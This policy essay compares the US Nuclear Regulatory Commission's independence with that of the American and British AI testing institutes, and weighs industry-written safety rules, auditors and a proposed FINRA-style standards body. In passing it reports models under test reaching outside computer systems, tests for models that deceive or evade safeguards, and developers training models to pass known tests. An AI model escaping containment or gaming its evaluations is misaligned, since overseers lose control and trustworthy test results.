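Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Nieh told an energy conference in June that regulators must act more quickly to meet soaring power needs. Nieh also defended the agency's autonomy with the phrase in that title, which closely follows a principle the NRC adopted in 1991. ClearPath, a conservative clean energy group, argues that companies need predictable licensing before they will invest, and that this keeps costs down for ordinary customers. It also stresses that both parties agree. In September a House committee unanimously approved six bills on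 matters such as hearings, staffing and independent technical review. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, supports more efficient licensing but thinks the reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence.

AI's demand for electricity has probably sped up changes that were coming anyway. The May 2025 order lists artificial intelligence among the industries nuclear power could supply. But Senator Domenici was already attacking overregulation in the 1990s, and Congress passed its two main reform laws in 2019 and 2024. The Texas permit is for a plant at a Dow chemical site, not a data center, although Amazon has invested in X-energy, which designed the reactor. The AI Now Institute also overstates how well the old NRC was protected when it describes an agency "shielded from political or industry influence" until 2025.

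The safeguards described so far aren't aimed at this kind of influence. An AI company that only buys electricity holds no NRC license, so it pays no fees to the agency and is unlikely to appear on the list of companies whose shares NRC staff can't own. It can still press the White House, which now has much more direct control over the commission.

### What a board can still offer

A board still publishes its disagreements. Because Baran and Burns explained their votes in 2019, outsiders can see what the majority gave up and judge its reasons. An agency with a single head leaves no such record unless staff leak one. Minority members can also tell Congress things that a chairman might not volunteer. For example, Commissioner Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, testified about the NRC's staff losses in 2025.

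But the law can no longer guarantee a minority on the commission. It bars a president from appointing more than three members from one party, but it doesn't require him to fill the other seats. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, neither of them a Democrat. Two Democrats remain at the NRC, but the president can now remove them at will, which makes it harder for them to dissent.

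Continuity on the commission has also weakened, mostly for reasons other than dismissals. Geiger counts only three commissioners who resigned early between 1977 and 2010. Since then, eight have left before their terms ended, seven of them by resigning. Because terms are staggered, a president who wants to clear out a predecessor's appointees still has to take a visible step to do so, and then get replacements through the Senate. These hurdles make a board steadier than CAISSI, whose directors have changed often, but they now only slow a determined president.

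A legislature that wants some part of AI regulation to survive a change of president would do better to write it into the statute than to rely on commissioners' tenure. Obama's chairman stopped work on Yucca Mountain, but judges ordered the NRC to resume because Congress had made the review a legal duty. The statute's wording also has to be firm. A December 2011 law required the NRC to make plants re-evaluate their flood and earthquake hazards, but it called for design updates only if necessary. In 2019, three commissioners' votes were enough to drop the general requirement that plants prepare for the new hazard estimates.

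## The American and British AI institutes

The NRC's duties come from acts of Congress, so a president needs new legislation to end one of them. Neither AI institute has this protection. CAISSI exists because one president told the Commerce Department to set it up. Its British counterpart, AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, and ministers could reorganize it without a vote in Parliament. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they avoid the NRC's arguments over fees. But neither can test a company's unreleased model without the company's consent, and during 2026 CAISSI lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

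### Names, missions and parent departments

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would put the center into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

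The institutes' work changed less than their names. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in summer 2026, reports that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Britain similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Both institutes belong to departments that exist partly to help industry grow. The Commerce Department's main mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, so some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. In Britain, the settlement that funded AISI also included £2 billion for a plan to exploit the economic opportunities of AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) likewise combines scaling up British AI firms and protecting the country from threats in one package.

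The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a similar conflict, but it granted permits, so its promotional side could get a doubtful reactor built. The most an AI institute can do for a developer is soften a test or keep quiet about the result. Moving CAISI to another department might not help much. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department is in an open dispute with one of the companies whose models CAISI tests.

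### Small budgets that developers don't pay

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The NRC had almost twice as much that year just for developing its advanced reactor rules. Transformer estimates that the center has about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan, split across two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology.

AISI has much more money than CAISSI. Its budget was £66 million in the year to March 2026, and DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says that CAISSI gets about an eighth as much as AISI, while Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding. Both ratios can be right if they use different budget figures. The first fits $10 million for CAISSI and £60 million (about $80 million) for AISI, and the second fits $15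 million and £66 million.

DSIT meant the £60 million to keep AISI's current work going, so the institute's budget would have slowly shrunk in real terms. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread that evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, AISI's budget would rise by two-thirds.

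A four-year plan gives some protection against threats like the one Senator Domenici made to the NRC in 1998, although DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between programs. CAISI depends on Congress for its funding every year. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Even the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte also proposed lifting a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew that too.

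Unlike nuclear utilities, which save money when Congress cuts the NRC's budget, AI developers save nothing when Congress keeps CAISSI small. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The request may still be self-interested, because a developer may prefer one familiar federal tester to dozens of unfamiliar state regulators. A wider draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have given CAISSI a legal basis while overriding many state AI laws. Still, a company that wants its tester to have more money is much less worrying than one that wants it to have less.

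Developers can also support government work by donating the use of their models. Britain's October package included a biosecurity initiative to which OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million in free model credits, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). At the companies' prices, these credits are worth more than three years of AISI's planned budget. AISI doesn't receive them, and they may well speed up useful work on detecting diseases. But a company can presumably stop giving credits if it dislikes a government decision, whereas an NRC licensee can't withdraw its fee. A government that has built a laboratory's work around donated models therefore has another reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

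### What developers let the institutes test

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The center has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The center announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on May 5, 2026.

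The center is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes access that is generous in some ways. Staff can evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

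But the announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no penalty for a company that refuses, and no rule about who decides what the public learns. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that hears about a serious flaw may decide for itself what to do. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website without explanation, as Rozen reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led first to an error page and later to the center's site.

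An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly said 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The NRC has up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which critics of the agency consider fast. A month may be enough to find out whether a model can break into a particular kind of computer system, but it is a short time to find problems that testers haven't thought of yet.

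Government testing also became less voluntary in June 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their hacking abilities, and Anthropic took both models down. The controls lasted about two weeks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said the controls had effectively created a licensing regime that could spread to other developers. A company thinking of refusing a government test now has to consider what else the government might do.

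That threat gives Lutnick far more added power than it gives the testers. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director briefed officials on the technical details or was briefed on them, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Cabinet members, White House aides and several business leaders had more. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. In June, a company could skip CAISSI entirely, whereas a company that wants to influence an NRC license has to deal with the engineers who review it, even if it also lobbies in Congress.

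AISI has no regulatory powers either. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in 2025, but neither is legally binding, and both also cover the use of the companies' products in public services. The institute has sometimes published results in a form that protected the developers. In May 2024 it reported weaknesses in five large models but identified the models only by color, so readers could not tell which companies had made them. A developer that disliked a report could, without breaking any rule, give AISI less time with its next model or provide a version with the safeguards still on.

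AISI still seems to get results. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, and none that CAISSI had. This is decent evidence that developers use AISI's work, but weaker evidence that the British testers are better, because developers choose whom to credit and some of CAISSI's findings may be classified.

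Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download one. This tends to skew what the public learns toward less capable models. CAISI's best-known published evaluations cover models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights and so couldn't have refused. The American developers that keep their weights private mostly have more capable models, and they have much more control over what testers see, including whether an institute sees the stronger models they use internally.

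### Hiring from the companies under test

The institutes face a more extreme version of the NRC's recruitment problem. Most people who know how to train and attack a frontier model learned to do so at a frontier developer, and only five companies have announced testing agreements with CAISI. Transformer describes the center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI, and the institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, a senior scientist who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

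AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. By 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and was advertising jobs at up to about £145,000. Roughly half of that was an allowance for technical skills, paid on top of an ordinary civil service salary. Ordinary American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. Senior researchers at frontier developers can earn several times either figure, so both institutes rely on people who want the work enough to take a large pay cut, or who can afford one for a few years.

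The second group raises concerns about future jobs, which research on other regulators suggests matter more than past ones. The federal conflict-of-interest rules that cover NRC officials also apply to CAISI's staff, and some British civil servants need permission to take outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. An official who hopes to join a developer has fewer favors to offer than an NRC reviewer, because neither institute approves anything. The danger is that the official could make a test slightly too easy, which would be hard for anyone outside the team to notice.

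Security agencies supply the institutes with staff, somewhat as the navy does for the NRC. In September 2025, AISI appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Someone with that background knows about hacking and is not beholden to an AI developer. But few intelligence officers have trained a frontier model, so they lack the direct experience that navy veterans usually have from running a reactor.

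### Collin Burns and what a neutral rule would have required

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, to run CAISI. Chris Fall replaced him within days. Fall had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Mitchell's sources said that the Commerce Department had selected Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and gave no reason beyond a wish to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his departure to his ties to Anthropic and says he lasted four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly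 to the administration's antipathy toward the company.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Burns could have started work before his paperwork was complete, and the department's statement is consistent with almost any motive. The timing supports the reports that blame his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

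The conflict of interest was real, because Burns would have supervised tests of his last employer's models, and people who leave AI developers often own shares in them. A careful government could have had good reasons to keep him out of the job, but officials would have needed a rule that applied regardless of which company he came from.

Existing rules cover some of this. Burns would have had to sell any Anthropic shares or stay out of cases that could affect their value. The one-year limit on cases involving a former employer would also have applied to Anthropic, which his résumé would have listed as his most recent employer. The Merrifield case at the NRC suggests a few additions. Burns could have listed his conflicts in writing before he started, and the department could have named a deputy in advance to handle everything involving Anthropic. An ethics lawyer, who has less of a stake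 in the administration's quarrels than the White House does, could have checked that the arrangement worked.

The best argument against recusal is that it would have left Burns too little of the job to do. Anthropic's Mythos was the model that worried Washington most that spring, and the head of a small center who couldn't discuss it would have been little use to the commerce secretary. It would therefore be reasonable to have a stricter rule for the director that bars anyone who has worked in the past year for a developer with a testing agreement. That rule would probably have excluded Burns, but it would also have excluded recent employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. It would have allowed Christiano, who left OpenAI years ago. The rule would be much too broad for ordinary staff, because the center would lose many of the people best able to test a model.

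None of the reports suggests that the administration applied such a rule, or that Burns's time at OpenAI bothered anyone. This makes it a case of political control, with a conflict of interest as a possible excuse. If researchers conclude that their employer's standing with the president decides whether they can work for the government, the center will find it harder to recruit from any company that might fall out of favor, including whichever company leads the field.

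Choosing someone from outside the industry didn't bring stability, as Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* and Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) both describe a resignation, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, instead wrote to Lutnick that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both men, but the evidence for that is much weaker in Fall's case. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to announce a permanent replacement within weeks, but the center still didn't have one in early November.

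### The halt to publication

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the president's executive order into effect. Officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo. The center could still test models and share results inside the government.

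The same executive order moved some of the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, which were to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

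There is a good case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model found a flaw in banking software could help someone attack a bank. But the NRC withholds details of plant security and still publishes most of its safety reviews. The center could likewise have withheld the attack method and published whether a model passed, what kinds of tests the center used and how long it had to run them.

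Budd (2026), a Republican senator, made a related argument in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He supported the NSA's involvement but pointed out that the center's published work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". That would be an improvement, but the officials who ordered the halt would still decide how much it could publish.

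The halt may not have been total. On July 17, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model, and before the end of the month NIST's website carried a joint assessment by AISI and CAISSI, which found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Perhaps the halt covered only American models, or officials made an exception for work with an ally. Khanna, who cited that assessment in his August letter, complained more narrowly that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. Trump's own AI plan had told the center to study that question and publish what it found where appropriate. In November, though, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

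The available evidence fits political control, with officials competing over who should handle security information, better than it fits regulatory capture. A developer would benefit if the government found a flaw and kept it quiet, but nobody has produced evidence that developers asked for the halt. A week before the Journal's story, OpenAI had called for a stronger center. American developers also stood to lose some useful publicity, because the published reviews had compared Chinese models unfavorably with theirs.

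Even so, the halt gave the companies an advantage. During the export-control dispute, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That summary may be accurate, but outsiders couldn't check it because the center's own reports were on hold. The public had to rely on a company's description of the government's tests, whereas at Davis-Besse the NRC had relied on a company's description of an inspection the company had done itself.

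### Answering to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center, so it isn't clear who took control from whom.

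ABC News reported in November that, according to two former officials, staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In one respect this is worse than a transfer, because it leaves no order that Congress could ask to see. The NRC's commissioners publish their votes, but if someone at the White House asks a CAISI tester to leave out a paragraph, the final report won't show the request.

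Critics worry that the arrangement allows officials to alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, though so far this is only a possibility. Others think that being close to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this view. The center tested a model and its director attended technical meetings, but other people made the decision. An expert who works near Cairncross is more likely to be present when such decisions are made.

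But the White House could have included the testers in its discussions without taking charge of them. Officials who want to know how dangerous a model is can read the center's report or question its director. The center's funding is also uncertain, because Congress sets its budget, and Budd's and Khanna's letters both show members asking for its work in public. If members can't see that work, they'll find it harder to argue for funding more of it.

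Britain's AI institute also has close ties to the head of government. Leung advises the prime minister on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and according to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. The British arrangement brings an expert from the institute into the prime minister's office, while the American one puts the institute's staff under White House officials. An adviser in Leung's position may still find it awkward to publish bad news about a company that her government is courting. No law requires AISI to publish its results, so a prime minister could order a halt like the American one just as quickly.

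## AI safety rules written, and checks paid for, by developers

Neither AI institute can set safety rules for developers, so most of the rules for a frontier model are in documents its developer wrote or helped to write. The NRC relies on industry documents too, but its staff can reject a draft, and the agency can order a plant to shut down. Governments have less control over three newer arrangements for AI. Laws in California and the European Union rely partly on company documents. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Several industry leaders also want a standards body funded by developers.

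| Arrangement | Who drafts the rules | Who pays for the checks | Who can refuse | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-endorsed guidance | The industry's trade body | Plant owners, through compulsory fees | NRC staff can reject any part | The NRC, which can demand more |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | The developer | Nobody can reject a weak framework | The state gets summaries and the public gets an edited framework |
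| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with heavy industry input | Developers, plus taxpayers for the EU AI Office | Developers can decline to sign, but the law still binds them | The EU AI Office |
| White House accord | Each developer | The developer | Any developer | The developer's board |
| Proposed standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Mostly developers | Any developer, until testing becomes mandatory | The body and some federal agencies |

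### Laws that rest on company documents

California enacted the first American law on frontier AI safety, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Each company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its safety practices, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of some risk assessments.

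If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, California can seek a penalty. The state would have nothing to enforce if the framework had never mentioned outside experts. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making precise commitments than by making vague ones. The developer can also drop the promise later by publishing a revised framework and giving its reasons.

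The penalty is also small. According to BillTrack50, the maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than five times as much over Davis-Besse.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The advocacy group also says SB 53 has no good way to keep up with the technology. A state agency must report each year on whether the law is out of date, but it can't update the law.

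SB 53 still isn't a good example of regulatory capture. Its three official sponsors were all advocacy groups, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, so the sponsors had reason to settle for disclosure. Disclosure also has some value. Before 2026, a developer could quietly ignore its own safety policy, but now an employee who notices can report it with legal protection, and the state can sue.

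The main weakness is that nobody outside the company has to agree that its framework is adequate. The law requires developers to describe how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". But if there are few official standards for testing a frontier model, developers are left mainly with the practices they agree on among themselves.

The EU's code of practice is closer to the guidance the NRC endorses. The AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code describes one accepted way to meet them. A developer can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, but must then show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. Under the safety chapter, each signatory agrees to write its own safety framework and send it to the EU AI Office, along with a report on each of its most capable models. The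 AI Office can find these documents inadequate and use its legal powers to ask for more, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, rather than developers to write the code. They took comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Model developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups were limited to large online meetings and written comments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave developers privileged access. The Commission replied that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants.

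This answer is partly reasonable. People who have to follow a rule often know best which parts of it won't work, and the NRC also met repeatedly with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) about its guide to emergency equipment. But those meetings were public, so outsiders could hear what the industry asked for, whereas minutes leave out a lot. The complaint shows that developers had a better opportunity to influence the code, but not that they weakened it. Comparing the code's successive drafts, which the Commission published, could show whether they did. Meta's refusal to sign the code is some evidence that the industry didn't get everything it wanted.

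### The White House accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

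A developer that wants to stop a model from breaking into other computer systems during a test would need, as a first layer, controls that monitor the model and detect an attempt. An internal team would then check that the monitoring worked and that engineers fixed any problems it found. An outside auditor would assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from everyone else and make sure that somebody acted on them. The example is realistic, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems.

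The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, didn't sign it.

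A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

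At a meeting on December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

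Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably use. A good auditor might use that month to help a company write a demanding standard. But each company still sets its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company's controls meet them even if anyone else would consider those controls too weak.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. A company that dislikes a harsh report can hire someone else the following year, and an auditor that knows this has a reason to be lenient. Publicly traded companies hire their own financial auditors too, but under a 2002 US law, a separate oversight board inspects the audit firms and disciplines them for poor work. No such board inspects AI auditors, and they don't need a license, so a developer could choose a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

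Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. The companies haven't promised to publish them or send them to CAISSI. Directors can do more with the findings than outsiders can, since directors can dismiss a chief executive. But the directors of a company racing its rivals also have a duty to shareholders, who would lose money if a release were delayed. If an auditor warned that a model was unsafe and the directors released it anyway, others might not find out about the warning.

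Pressure from outside the accord could give it more force. The head of the Federal Trade Commission is on the task force, and his agency can pursue companies for deceiving the public, so signing the accord and then ignoring it might be risky for a developer. The government also showed in June, when its export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline, that it can punish a developer without a safety law. But that was political control, and a company the White House favors might have little to fear from it.

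The elected government's own policy explains the accord's light terms at least as well as capture by the industry does. The administration openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised that preference on the day of the signing, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Some of the companies had asked for stricter terms. Amodei had already called for a federal agency able to block a model's release immediately, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

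### Demis Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the most ambitious proposal. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, he called for a "Standards Body" overseen by the federal government but funded mostly by industry. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

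The body would first choose benchmarks and the score on each that makes a model "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would voluntarily share them for up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

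Developers would help to design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to build enough expertise to write its own tests later and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them without making it any safer. A nuclear utility would have a similar advantage if it knew which pipes an NRC inspector planned to check.

Most of Hassabis's rivals reacted warmly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology companies, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

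Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Technology companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting safety standards. The story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), adds that it wasn't clear who would fund the regulator, what it would test or how closely the SEC would supervise it.

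Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of 2026, but in early December it was still a proposal. Clayton's task force may yet let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this kind of organization well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

### How FINRA works

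FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by fees on its members. It writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It can investigate, fine and expel its members. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that most brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to do business. Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on its board.

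The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. According to Cato, the SEC has tightened this supervision over the years, often through informal pressure, so that the federal government has increasingly determined the rules. A regulator funded like FINRA but without this supervision would be much weaker.

The SEC's powers over FINRA also come from securities law, so a mandatory test for AI models would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises an industry organization that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, so Kahn isn't quite right to describe the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority over such bodies. FERC can send back a standard if it isn't satisfied, much as NRC staff can reject a guide.

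FINRA's critics think it is too easy on the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring them over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

SLCG, a consulting firm, examined FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms that year, while SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits and had only public information, so its count may be too high, but it's hard to believe that the right number was zero.

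Other critics object to self-regulation for nearly the opposite reason. The Washington Examiner ran an article calling for FINRA's abolition, arguing that private bodies shouldn't exercise government powers in secret, a year before it published an opinion piece supporting an AI version of FINRA (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). A brokerage that thinks a FINRA rule is too strict can't vote anyone out of office over it. An AI startup would have the same complaint about a standards body led by its largest competitors.

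Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most startups, but the body would decide where the frontier begins, and its tests would also cover open-weight and foreign models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheaper Chinese rival to the leading American models, in the same week as his essay. If the tests had been mandatory, an organization funded by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have decided whether Americans could use it. Kimi K3's safeguards against hacking were so weak that it might well have deserved to fail. Even so, George Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of power over new competitors, and a public agency should make the final decision to exclude a model.

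### The credit-rating objection

In July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raised a more general worry about developers funding their own evaluators. Their paper, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compares these developers with the companies that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been the chief AI adviser at NIST.

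A bank that wanted to sell a bond backed by home loans needed a rating agency to say how safe the bond was. The bank paid for the rating and could go to another agency if it expected a higher rating there, so an agency with strict methods risked losing customers. Investors suffered if the rating was wrong, but they had no say in which agency provided it. Many mortgage bonds with top ratings later collapsed.

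Rating agencies were dangerous because the issuers they rated both paid them and chose them. The comparison fits the accord's auditors very well, because each developer can pick its own. It fits a single standards body less well, because if every developer had to use the same testers and pay a fixed fee, none could punish the testers by going elsewhere. Nuclear utilities have paid most of the NRC's costs for decades without being able to withhold money from it, and the agency's most serious budget threat came from a senator.

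But Hassabis's body would begin with that combination. While testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can withhold its model and might also stop paying. Even after testing became compulsory, the members together might be able to keep the body's budget small. A developer on the board could do from inside what Senator Domenici had to do through Congress.

A majority of outsiders on the board would help, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift". A retired professor with no ties to the industry might join the board, then accept a consulting contract from an AI company or invest in one. She would still count as a public member, even though her interests had changed. Rules against such ties would have to apply throughout a member's term.

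Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts. The first, writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", would receive no industry money. Developers would pay for the second, the shared software and equipment that all testers use. The third, testing the models, would go to institutions with a record of serving the public. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining a research organization that can handle classified work, such as RAND, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

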